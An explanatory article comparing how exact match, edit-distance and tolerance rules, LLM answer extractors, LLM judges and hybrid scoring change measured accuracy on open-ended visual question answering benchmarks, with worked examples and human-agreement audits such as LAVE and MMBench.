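# LLM Answer Extractors and Judges in Open-Ended Visual Question Answering: How They Change Measured Accuracy Compared with Exact Match

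## How free-text answers about images are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image, such as what colour a car is, how many people are waiting, or what a shop sign reads. Current systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Some benchmarks provide a list of options, but in open-ended VQA the model writes its answer freely, so researchers need a way to decide whether that answer counts as correct.

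Until about 2023, a short script usually decided whether an answer was correct by comparing strings. Many benchmark builders now use a large language model (LLM) for part or all of the scoring. The choice of method can change the reported accuracy of the same answers by several percentage points. Ye, Niu and colleagues found in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) that string rules reject many correct answers. LLMs also make grading errors.

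### What an open-ended item contains

An item consists of an image, a question and one or more reference answers, which the benchmark's creators or annotators recorded as correct. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) established this format. It gathered three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and collected brief answers to each question from ten people. For the photographs, 89.32% of the answers were a single word.

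Even so, the ten people often disagreed. A question about a photograph drew 2.70 distinct answers on average, though some of the variety was harmless, since "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same object. Later benchmarks often store fewer reference answers. In *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) built ST-VQA, a dataset about text in photographs, such as signs and labels, and kept one or two answers per question. When they collected ten answers for 1,000 random questions from the dataset, the majority agreed with the stored answer 84.1% of the time.

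Modern VLMs word their answers in ways that the annotators who wrote the reference answers were told to avoid, such as using full sentences, explanations and units. No list of reference answers can include every acceptable wording, so the benchmark needs a rule for how far a response may differ from the list.

### Exact match and the ten-annotator rule

Exact match, the strictest rule, scores a response 1 if its string equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If a question has several reference answers, matching any one is enough, as in *DocVQA* (2020), a benchmark about document images.

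Almost everyone cleans up the strings before comparing them, which gives normalised exact match. VQA's *Results Format Overview*, which documents the official evaluation code, lists the steps. The code puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't"). It removes full stops except in decimals and deletes commas between digits, so 100,978 becomes 100978. It replaces other punctuation with a space, but keeps apostrophes and colons, because a colon often belongs to a clock time. References go through the same steps. These steps only deal with typography, so one extra content word in the response still breaks the match.

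Agrawal and colleagues did not use plain exact match, because they had ten human answers per question and wanted to use them as votes:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

An answer that three people gave therefore earns full marks under the formula. According to a footnote, however, the code averages the formula over all ten ways of choosing nine of the ten annotators. This keeps machine scores consistent with human ones, since a person can only be compared with the nine others. If one annotator gave the model's answer, nine of the subsets contain that annotator and yield 1/3 each, and the remaining subset yields 0, so the average is 0.3. With two matching annotators, eight subsets yield 2/3 and two yield 1/3, which averages to 0.6. Three matches give 0.9, and four or more give 1.

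This rule can give full marks to conflicting answers, such as when five people answer "yes" and five answer "no". *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field's datasets and algorithms, reports that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, where one might expect about 50%. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues' always-"yes" baseline scored 70.81% on these questions, although only 58.83% of the human yes/no answers were "yes". The baseline scored higher than that share because "yes" still earned credit on questions where it was a minority answer.

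The same rule is strict about wording. Agrawal and colleagues accepted this strictness and rejected softer measures based on word similarity, because those tend to group words like "left" and "right" that a grader has to distinguish. Human agreement was above 95% on yes/no questions and below 76% on the rest, and they suggested that this was partly because the rule doesn't account for synonyms and plurals.

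### Edit distance, numeric tolerance and substrings

Benchmarks about text in images ran into a different problem. A model could find the right sign and misread one letter, and exact match would give it nothing. Biten and colleagues proposed Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS) for this case. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string, as *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) writes it out, gives a normalised distance NL between 0 and 1. Then:

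score = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The script takes the best score over the references for each question, then averages over all questions. Biten and colleagues explained the threshold by saying that a response that is more than half wrong probably comes from the wrong text, while a smaller difference looks like a reading error. *DocVQA* adopted ANLS as its main metric for the same reason. *InfographicVQA* (2021) specifies that both strings are converted to lower case first. Without this step, comparing "STOP" with "stop" would give a score of 0 because every character differs.

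In a worked example from PyPI's *ANLS*, a Python package based on a competition script, the response "CocaCola" scores 0.89 against the reference "Coca Cola" because it lacks one of nine characters, while "Cola" scores 0. If a response contains the reference word for word plus some extra text, every extra character counts as an edit, and the score drops to 0 once the extra text is as long as the reference. A short answer wrapped in a sentence therefore almost always scores 0. A wrong answer can still score well if it differs from the reference by only a few characters. For example, the year 2009 scores 0.75 against a reference of 2008 because one of its four characters differs.

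Charts need a numeric tolerance, because nobody can read the height of a bar exactly. *PlotQA* (2019), a benchmark on scientific plots, counted a floating-point answer as correct if it lay within 5% of the true value and required an exact match for text. Even with that margin, human accuracy on a subset of its questions was 80.47%, and most of the human errors were a matter of numerical precision. *ChartQA* (2022) took over the rule, usually called relaxed accuracy:

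correct if |response − reference| ÷ |reference| ≤ 0.05 for numbers, and exact match for everything else

With a 5% margin, any number from 38 to 42 passes when the reference is 40. The response must first parse as a number, so "about 40" falls back to exact match and fails. The margin is too loose for years. Applied literally to a reference of 2008, it accepts every year from 1908 to 2108. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to *ChartQA*, requires exact match for years, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers and uses ANLS for text.

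Substring matching, the loosest of the string rules, counts a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this as the formula for OCRBench, a text-reading benchmark, and *MME-VideoOCR* (2025) applies it to text in videos, but only for pure transcription tasks. The rule doesn't penalize a model for answering in full sentences, but it ignores everything in the response besides the match. Without a check for word boundaries, it also matches a reference of "no" to "snow". Ye and colleagues use a stricter version that matches only whole words and skips references of three characters or fewer.

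### Extractor, judge and hybrid scoring

An LLM can enter this process at different points, and the point of entry determines which mistakes it can make.

An LLM extractor reduces a model's response to a short answer, which a fixed rule then scores. In *MathVista* (2023), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning about images, the VLM writes a full response, an LLM such as GPT-4 extracts the short answer, and a script converts that answer to the required format, such as an integer, and compares it with the reference. The extractor does not need to know the reference and is not supposed to solve the question. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs understand text shown as an image, instructs its GPT-based extractor to recover only what the model answered, without filling in a missing answer or repairing the reasoning. Otherwise, the score would partly reflect the extractor's ability.

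An LLM judge gives the verdict itself. A script prompts the LLM with the question, the reference answers and the response, usually with instructions and sometimes with solved examples, then converts its verdict into a score. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, framed the task as rating a candidate answer against a set of references. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses its judge only to decide whether the response means the same as the reference. Many judges receive only text, not the image. Ye and colleagues' judge is one of these, so it can recognise a paraphrase of the reference but cannot check whether the reference is correct.

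Extractors and judges can score synonyms differently. Suppose the reference is "sofa" and the response is "There is a large couch by the window." A good extractor returns "couch", which fails an exact match with "sofa". A judge can accept it, but nobody can check the judge's decision by rerunning a simple rule. Some benchmarks use an extractor followed by a judge. *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a test of logical reasoning, uses GPT to extract every answer, then matches options by rule, checks puzzle solutions with scripts, and sends only free-form answers to a GPT judge.

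Hybrid scoring runs exact match first and consults a judge only about the answers that fail. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, applies normalised exact match and then gives the remaining answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sees the image, the question, the response and the reference. This saves LLM calls and protects literal matches from a judge's mistakes. (It differs from the fallback in *MMBench* (2023) and *VLMEvalKit* (2024), where the LLM called after a failed match only extracts the chosen option.)

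A hybrid score can never be lower than the exact-match score on the same answers. Write E for the exact-match result on one answer and J for the verdict the judge gives or would give, each 0 or 1. The hybrid result is

H = E + (1 − E) × J

If E is 1, H is 1. If E is 0, H equals J, which is at least 0. So H ≥ E for every answer and on average. The gap between the two scores is the share of answers that exact match rejected and the judge accepted. A higher hybrid score is therefore not evidence that the judge was right, because a judge that accepted every answer would produce the largest rise. The guarantee that H ≥ E requires a first stage that scores every answer 0 or 1. If a judge replaced every ANLS score below 1, a response with 0.89 could fall to 0.

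### One question under every rule

Suppose the question is "What does the sign say?" and the reference answer is "stop", which is close to a sample item from Biten and colleagues. Five models answer "Stop", "The sign says STOP", "stop sign", "slow" and "stop or slow". The first two are clearly correct. The table also counts "stop sign" as correct because Ye and colleagues list it as a semantically correct reply to this question, though a strict grader could object that the word "sign" is not on the sign. "Slow" is wrong, and "stop or slow" is wrong because it does not commit to one answer.

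The table assumes that every string rule compares text in lower case and that all ten annotators wrote "stop". The LLM rows show what an extractor or judge should return if it follows its instructions, not measured results.

| Scoring method | "Stop" | "The sign says STOP" | "stop sign" | "slow" | "stop or slow" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Normalised exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
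| VQA accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| ANLS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Relaxed accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Substring match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Extractor, then exact match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| LLM judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Hybrid scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The score in the VQA row depends on the annotators' answers. If two of the ten annotators had written "stop sign", that answer would have scored 0.6. Relaxed accuracy works like exact match here because no number is involved.

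ANLS narrowly rejects "stop sign" because five of its nine characters are extra, a distance of 0.56 from "stop". "Slow" differs from "stop" in two of four letters, a distance of exactly 0.5, and also scores 0 by Biten and colleagues' formula. But the package description on PyPI gives credit for a similarity of exactly 0.5, which contradicts the formula on the same page, and Hugging Face's evaluation script, *vqa evaluate*, also gives that credit. Under that script, the wrong answer "slow" scores 0.5 while the correct "stop sign" scores 0, and the ANLS accuracy becomes 30%.

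The extractor row assumes faithful extraction. "Stop sign" is already short, so the extractor returns it unchanged and exact match rejects it. "Stop or slow" has no clear final answer, and *VISTA-Bench* treats such outputs as invalid. An unfaithful extractor might return "stop", which would pass exact match.

### False accepts, false rejects and the accuracy identity

A false accept is a wrong answer scored as correct, and a false reject is a correct answer scored as wrong. In the table, substring match makes one false accept ("stop or slow") and exact match makes two false rejects.

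For any method that scores each answer 0 or 1, these errors account for the whole difference between the measured accuracy and the true one. The answers a method counts as correct are all the truly correct ones, minus the false rejects, plus the false accepts. Dividing by the number of answers gives

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of false accepts − share of false rejects

where both shares are fractions of all answers. For exact match in the table, 60% + 0% − 40% = 20%. For substring match, 60% + 20% − 0% = 80%.

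The two kinds of error can cancel out. A judge that rejected "stop sign" and accepted "stop or slow" would also report the true accuracy of 60%, even though two of its five verdicts were wrong. A match between measured and true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct, and anyone who used those verdicts to study a model's mistakes would be misled.

### Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa

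To find the errors, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and cross-tabulate the results. *VisualNeedle* reports such an audit of 1,800 responses:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grading: correct | 790 | 61 | 851 |
| Automatic grading: incorrect | 3 | 946 | 949 |
| Total | 793 | 1,007 | 1,800 |

If the human verdicts are taken as correct, the 61 are false accepts and the 3 are false rejects. Adding the false accepts to the human-graded accuracy and subtracting the false rejects gives the automatic grader's accuracy (44.06% + 3.39% − 0.17% = 47.28%).

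Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 790 ÷ 851 = 92.8%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the method accepts, here 790 ÷ 793 = 99.6%. False accepts lower precision and false rejects lower recall, so comparing the two shows which error a method makes more often.

At the same error rates, precision is also lower on harder benchmarks, because there are more wrong answers to accept. *VisualNeedle*'s grading accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. If its error rates held on a benchmark where models get only 10% of questions right, measured accuracy would be about 15.4% and precision would fall to about 65%.

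Raw agreement in the table is 1,736 of 1,800, or 96.4%. That figure can flatter a grader when most answers fall on one side: where 95% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the humans 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both raters would give the same grade if each graded at random but kept its own overall rate of "correct" grades. For *VisualNeedle*, adding the probability that both pick "correct" to the probability that both pick "incorrect" gives 0.473 × 0.441 + 0.527 × 0.559 = 0.503, so kappa is (0.964 − 0.503) ÷ (1 − 0.503) = 0.93. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0.

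All these figures depend on which answers were counted. *VisualNeedle* counts every answer its hybrid procedure scored, including exact matches that the judge never saw. If those matches were all correct, the judge's precision on the answers it graded was below 92.8%. Ye and colleagues tested their judge only on answers that the official rule had rejected, so the two precision figures are not directly comparable.

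## Using an LLM only to extract the answer: MMBench and later benchmarks

Benchmarks began using LLM extractors partly because many VLMs in 2023 replied with a sentence when asked for an option letter, and scripts that looked for the letter marked those answers wrong.

### Rules first, then an LLM

The April 2024 revision of *MMBench*, the source of the figures below, contains 3,217 multiple-choice questions about images. Its script first searches the response for an option letter. If that fails, it sends GPT-4 the question, the options and the response, and GPT-4 returns the letter of the option that fits. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to use only the literal meaning of the text, without outside knowledge, and to return "Z" if no option fits. In the prompt's two worked examples, "a cute teddy bear" matches the option "teddy bear", while "Spider" gets a Z because the options are a teddy bear,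 a rabbit, a cat and a dog.

The letter search failed on some responses from GPT-4V, one of the strongest VLMs of the time, because the model refused or was unable to answer, worded the answer differently from the option, or mentioned several option letters. LLM extraction helps most with the reworded answers. A refusal contains no answer, so the LLM should output Z, which scores 0. If there are several letters, the LLM has to work out which one the response settled on, if any.

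To check the extractors, the developers sampled about 420 responses that the letter search could not read, and volunteers picked the matching option for each. GPT-4 chose the same option as the volunteers in 91.5% of cases, InternLM2-7B (a small open model) in 87%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 85%. The developers then rescored the VLMs with four extractors, and the table shows six of the twelve VLMs they list. Scores are low partly because *MMBench* asks each question once per option, rotating the options each time, and gives credit only if the VLM is right every time.

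| VLM | Letter search only | InternLM2-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 19.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 26.0 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 43.7 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4V | 71.8 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
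| Qwen-VL-Max | 72.9 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 76.2 |

The choice of extractor changed a model's score by at most 1.4 points (VisualGLM-6B), and by at most 0.3 points for the three strongest models. But using any extractor at all raised VisualGLM-6B's score by at least 16.7 points and Qwen-VL-Plus's by at least 18.2.

Extractors that disagree with people on 9% to 15% of cases still produce nearly the same scores because they only handle responses that the letter search can't read. The letter search could read 91.8% of GPT-4V's responses, which left 8.2% for the extractor. If the extractor differed from a person on 8.5% of those, that would affect about 0.7% of all responses. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong options, which score 0 either way, and some of the rest cancel out.

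### From option letters to free-form answers

This stability doesn't necessarily carry over to open-ended questions. A list of options gives the extractor every possible answer, and the scoring rule then only compares two letters. Without the list, the extractor must identify which words in the response are the answer, and those words must exactly match a reference.

*MMBench* also tested LLM matching on open-ended questions, but the LLM rated similarity instead of extracting answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared responses to 1,000 questions from each of three VQA datasets with the reference answers and rated each response from 1 to 5. On one of the datasets, GQA, the VLM Flamingo scored 33.6% under exact match and MiniGPT-4 scored 22.4%, but their average ratings were 2.75 and 2.74. Much of MiniGPT-4's deficit came from wording. For example, exact match rejected its answer "leather bag is on right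 side" because the reference was "right". An extractor could have reduced that answer to "right", but it could not have fixed "bicycle" for "bike", which are synonyms like "couch" and "sofa".

*MathVista* avoids most of this problem by making questions with textual answers multiple-choice and using free-form questions only for numerical answers. The free-form questions make up 2,749 of the 6,141, and their answers are integers, decimals or lists. A hint in each question fixes the format, for example a number with one decimal place. GPT-4 then extracts the answer from the response, given the hint, the question and five worked examples. In one example, the response places a graph's peak between 2007 and 2008, and the extracted answer is the list [2007, 2008]. *VisAidMath* (2024), a benchmark of mathematical problems that call for visual aids, adopted the same approach, also with GPT-4 as the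 extractor.

In a preliminary study of 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer correctly more than 99.5% of the time, so it made at most one error. This is a good result, but the sample is small enough that even with no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The responses also came from 2023 VLMs, and the result may not hold for models that write pages of reasoning before they answer.

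### What VLMEvalKit does without a judge

Many researchers use a shared toolkit instead of writing their own scoring script, so the toolkit's defaults affect their results. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit uses an LLM to extract the answer from the VLM's output if the user supplies a key for an LLM service. Otherwise, it uses exact matching, which looks for "Yes", "No" or an option letter in the output. Exact matching works only for yes/no and multiple-choice tasks, so it cannot score free-form answers.

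The documentation calls the LLM a "judge" even when it only extracts answers, so a "judge model" listed in a results file may not have graded anything. In MMBench-Video, which the toolkit also runs, the LLM does grade answers. The default LLM is one of OpenAI's GPT models, but users can run a local one instead. The documentation gives the example of a version of InternLM2 with only 1.8 billion parameters and warns that evaluation may fail if the local model follows instructions poorly.

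Updates to the toolkit can also change scores. VLMEvalKit's *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, the project's README, lists an August 2025 update that sends more responses to the LLM extractor and slightly raises scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores from before and after the update are thus not quite comparable, even for the same responses. In September 2025 the developers added an option to separate a model's reasoning from its final answer, and strongly recommended it for models that reason at length. They also added a new file format for long outputs, because a spreadsheet cell cuts off text after 32,767 characters, which can remove the final answer before extraction.

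### Recent benchmarks: LEMON, SpatialViz-Bench and MedVision

Extraction does not suit every open-ended question. *LEMON* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about lecture videos with 3,413 multiple-choice questions and 768 open-ended ones. The open-ended tasks involve summarizing a video and translating its content, and an extractor would be of little use there because the whole response is the answer.

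The extraction method can also affect findings about the models themselves. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialViz-Bench*, found that several open VLMs became less accurate on spatial puzzles when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Longer responses are harder to parse, so extraction errors could have caused the drop. They therefore extracted the option letters with two fixed rules, a truncated letter match and a pattern for the full answer format. For three models, accuracy fell by 8.22, 5.18 and 8.47 points under the letter match and by 7.29, 5.01 and 9.66 points under the full pattern. The two rules' results differed by at most 1.19 points for any model, so the choice between them does not explain the effect. The test compares only the size of the drop, so it would not detect correct answers that both rules might miss.

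Removing the options had a much larger effect than changing the rule. When Wang and colleagues made their cube-counting task fill-in-the-blank, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 14.17. They attribute the drop to losing the options, which give a model clues and a chance to correct itself. Multiple-choice and open-ended scores on the same task therefore differ for reasons that a better extractor cannot fix.

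MedVision, a benchmark of measurement and detection in medical images, reports two versions of its results, both described in its *LLM-judge output parsing*. The strict version accepts an answer only between a pair of answer tags, so a model that measures correctly but writes the number in a LaTeX box gets no credit. For the format-robust version, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reads every response and looks for the answer anywhere in it. The results table covers 18 VLMs.

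| Task | Responses | Strict | Format-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle and distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The page calls these percentages success rates, but they measure how often a script could read an answer, not how often the answer was correct. The strict figures equal 100% minus the share of responses that the strict pattern rejected. Some of the recovered answers are presumably wrong, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller than the gain in success rate. On the tumour task, Llama-3.2-11B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, and on angles and distances the strict pattern rejected 90.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's responses. A researcher who saw only the strict results could easily conclude that these models cannot do the measurement tasks.

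Gemma is an extractor here, although the developers call it a judge. It receives neither the image nor the reference answer, and it isn't asked whether a value is correct. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer. A script then finds that quote in the original response and reads the digits from there, so Gemma cannot add a number that the VLM never wrote. If the strict pattern has already found an answer, that answer is always kept. Gemma still processes those responses, which lets the developers check how often it agrees with the pattern.

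An extractor's output can change from run to run even with sampling turned off and on identical hardware, because of small numerical differences in the software that runs the model. When the extracted answer changes, the fixed rule's verdict can change too. MedVision advises users to publish the saved extractions instead of expecting a rerun to reproduce them.

### Errors peculiar to extraction

An extractor can supply an answer that the model never gave. *MathVista* prints a response from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to a question about the sine of an angle. Bard set up the right fraction, 8/10, but simplified it to 3/5 instead of 4/5. A faithful extractor returns 3/5, which is scored as wrong, but one that corrects the arithmetic returns 4/5, a false accept that credits the VLM with the extractor's work. The literal-meaning instruction in *MMBench* is meant to prevent this. The quote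 check in MedVision would block an invented number, but it might not help here, since 8/10 is in the response.

A response can also contain several candidate answers. When asked which number was missing from a sequence, the VLM mPLUG-Owl replied that 13 numbers were missing and that the missing number could be 3. In another printed example, Bard calculated a length of 11 cm and then chose option D, which was 5 cm. Both responses are wrong whichever candidate the extractor picks, but in other cases the choice decides the score. Taking the first number gives a false accept if the model writes the right number partway through its reasoning but ends on a different one, and a false reject if it starts with a wrong number and then corrects itself. The benchmark needs a stated policy, such as taking the final answer, and the extractor has to follow it.

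Finally, some scripts guess when they can't match a response to an option. The script for *MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, looks first for an option letter, then for the text of an option, and then asks GPT-3.5 Turbo. If that also finds no match, the script picks an option at random. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 Turbo to output only A, B, C or D, with no equivalent of the "Z" for responses that match no option, which pushes the LLM to guess as well.

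A random pick among four options is right a quarter of the time. GPT-4V refused to answer 1.8% of the time on *MMBench*, so a random fallback would add about 0.45 percentage points to its accuracy on a single pass, all from refusals wrongly marked correct. Hu and colleagues rarely needed the LLM, so the effect on their published scores is probably small. It would be larger for a model that refuses often or runs out of space before it answers. This error can't occur on open-ended questions, because they have no options to pick from.

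### When extraction moves a score a lot

Extraction usually changes scores less than judging because it only removes the words around an answer, so a synonym of the reference answer still fails the match. If the VLM already gives short answers, the extractor has nothing to remove and the score doesn't change.

If a script keeps every answer that its rule can read, extraction also cannot raise accuracy by more than the share of responses that the rule could not read. In a single pass over the questions in *MMBench*, the letter search failed on 2.5% of Gemini Pro Vision's responses, and extraction added 0.8 points. It failed on 35.2% of VisualGLM-6B's responses, and extraction added 23.2 points, raising accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1%. This moved VisualGLM-6B past four models that had been 8 to 18.5 points ahead of it.

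So a large gain from extraction mostly reflects poor formatting rather than poor vision. OpenFlamingo v2, by contrast, formatted its answers well but often chose the wrong option. The letter search could read over 99% of its responses, yet the model scored 2.6% when it had to be right on every rotation of the options.

An extractor and a judge should give similar scores when the answer is a number or an option letter, because these have few paraphrases and a good extractor recovers nearly everything that a judge would accept. The scores differ more when the answers are names, objects or descriptions.

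## LAVE and the first comparisons of LLM judges with human raters

A judge that accepts synonyms is useful only if people would mostly agree with its verdicts. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested this by having people and LLMs rate the same answers. The LLMs, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the studies' list of reasons why exact match rejects correct answers is still relevant. The studies reached different conclusions about how good LLM judges are, largely because they gave their human raters different instructions.

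### How LAVE rates an answer

Mañas and colleagues introduced LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), which uses a text-only judge to rate each response 1 if incorrect, 2 if ambiguous or incomplete, and 3 if correct.

The prompt describes this scale and adds the instruction "Give the rationale before rating." Eight worked examples follow, each with a question, references, a response, a written reason and a rating. In one, the response "pink" gets a 1 because the references for a car's colour are "red" and "scarlet". "They are resting" gets a 2 when all the references are "sitting", since people who sit are often resting but not always. "Horse" gets a 3 against the reference "Horse statue", because the question already asked about a sculpture. Yes/no questions have eight examples of their own, in one of which "smiling" is rejected as an answer to whether a boy looks happy.

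Before filling in the prompt, the script removes reference answers that occur less than 25% as often as the most common one. If eight of ten annotators wrote "giraffe" and one wrote "elephant", the script drops "elephant", because one vote is 12.5% of eight. An answer from a single annotator survives only if no other answer has more than four votes.

The script then takes the last character of the judge's output as the rating r and converts it:

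score = (r − 1) ÷ 2

LAVE converts its three ratings to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its average score is therefore not quite the percentage of correct answers, because it includes half credits.

Mañas and colleagues ran LAVE with two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Vicuna 13B, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tuned the prompt for Flan-T5 and reused it unchanged for the others, so GPT-3.5 might have done better with a prompt written for it.

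### Five human ratings for each answer

The comparison with human raters used answers from BLIP-2, PromptCap (a captioning system that works with GPT-3) and two versions of the older VLM BLIP, one fine-tuned on the VQAv2 dataset and the other on VG-QA. The questions came from VQAv2, VG-QA (which has one reference answer per question) and OK-VQA (where some questions require outside knowledge). Nine combinations of system and dataset, with 2,450 questions each, gave about 22,100 answers.

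Five crowd workers marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They saw the image and the question but no reference answers, whereas the LLM saw the references but no image. An answer's human score was 1 if at least four workers accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise.

The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters, was 62 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Many of the questions caused disagreement. For example, two of five workers accepted "kitten" as the breed of a cat, and three accepted "luggage" as the contents of a boat, although the contents can't be determined from the picture. This disagreement limits how closely any automatic method can match the human scores.

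Mañas and colleagues measured that closeness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 if two methods put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over all the answers, VQA accuracy (the ten-annotator rule) scored 60.13 and LAVE with GPT-3.5 scored 68.91. BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural network's representation of each word, scored only 31.47. They suggest that BERTScore suits full sentences better than answers of one or two words.

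The two open judges scored lower, with Flan-T5 at 64.99 and Vicuna at 64.05. A variant of VQA accuracy that replaces exact match with edit distance scored 63.91 without any LLM, so most of the advantage on this measure depended on using GPT-3.5. The open judges had a larger lead on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, where they reached 62.14 and 60.64 and no metric without an LLM exceeded 55.75.

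A rank correlation also cannot show whether a judge is too lenient overall. If a judge raised every score by the same amount, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the correlation.

### Why exact match rejected correct answers

Of the answers, 3,601 (16.33%) scored below 0.5 on VQA accuracy even though at least four of the five workers accepted them. Another 379 (1.72%) scored above 0.5 even though at most one worker accepted them. String matching therefore erred mostly by scoring answers too low, and Ye and colleagues found an undercount of up to 10.8 points in their 2026 tests of newer models.

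Mañas and colleagues attribute the 379 cases to disagreement between the crowd workers and the datasets' original annotators. The ten-annotator rule may also contribute, because an answer given by only two of the ten annotators scores 0.6.

To find out why correct answers failed to match, they sorted 400 such cases by hand, 100 from each of four combinations of system and dataset. The examples below are pairs of wordings that did not match, except where the table gives a single answer.

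| Reason | Share of the 400 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25% | "balance" and "skating", for what some sticks are for |
| Too much or too little detail, or extra words | 27.75% | "on the right" and "right" |
| Synonym | 21.0% | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
| Broad or bad question, or a generic answer | 18.0% | "many", for the number of sheep |
| The human raters were wrong | 8.25% | none given |
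| Same word stem or different formatting | 5.75% | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% | "vegetables" and "carrots" |
| The system answered "unknown" | 3.75% | none given |
| The question could refer to several objects | 2.0% | "billboard" and "street sign" |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some cases have more than one reason. An extractor could remove extra words like those in "on the right", but it could fix few of the other cases. Even a text-only judge struggles with the largest group. If the references mention only balance and the response is "skating", the judge has to guess, without seeing the picture, whether skating is plausible.

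Not all of the 3,601 were false rejects. If the workers were wrong in 8.25% of them, as in the sample, about 300 should not be counted. Some people would also not accept "many" as a correct count of sheep.

On the 400 cases, LAVE came closer to the human scores than VQA accuracy did, especially for synonyms and wordy answers. For instance, GPT-3.5 accepted "american" for a flag's country when the references were "usa" and "united states of america". LAVE was less successful with broad questions and questions with several valid answers, where Flan-T5 generally did better than GPT-3.5.

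### Where LAVE lost its advantage

The overall correlation hides large differences between the nine combinations of system and dataset. The last column shows LAVE with GPT-3.5 minus VQA accuracy.

| System | Dataset | VQA accuracy | LAVE, Flan-T5 | LAVE, GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQAv2 | 71.54 | 71.19 | 74.25 | +2.71 |
| BLIP-2 | VG-QA | 41.19 | 59.94 | 60.19 | +19.00 |
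| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 48.65 | 59.85 | 61.47 | +12.82 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 65.82 | 64.18 | 71.99 | +6.17 |
| PromptCap | OK-VQA | 48.24 | 58.67 | 57.39 | +9.15 |
| BLIP (trained on VG-QA) | VQAv2 | 84.85 | 71.67 | 83.63 | −1.22 |
| BLIP (trained on VG-QA) | OK-VQA | 70.38 | 66.03 | 69.97 | −0.41 |
| BLIP (trained on VQAv2) | VG-QA | 41.90 | 54.50 | 58.47 | +16.57 |
| BLIP (trained on VQAv2) | OK-VQA | 68.84 | 63.87 | 67.57 | −1.27 |

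With GPT-3.5, the best judge Mañas and colleagues tested, LAVE's correlation with human ratings was slightly lower than VQA accuracy's in three of the four BLIP rows, although they describe it as slightly higher for BLIP. With Flan-T5, LAVE's correlation was lower than VQA accuracy's in five of the nine rows, including all three for VQAv2.

The LAVE paper attributes the BLIP results to the quality of the answers. BLIP's answers had an average human score of 0.5293, against 0.7552 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap, so more of them were wrong. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but the GPT-3.5 judge sometimes did. It accepted answers that made sense for the picture but didn't answer the question, such as "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" for a question about what the device generally does.

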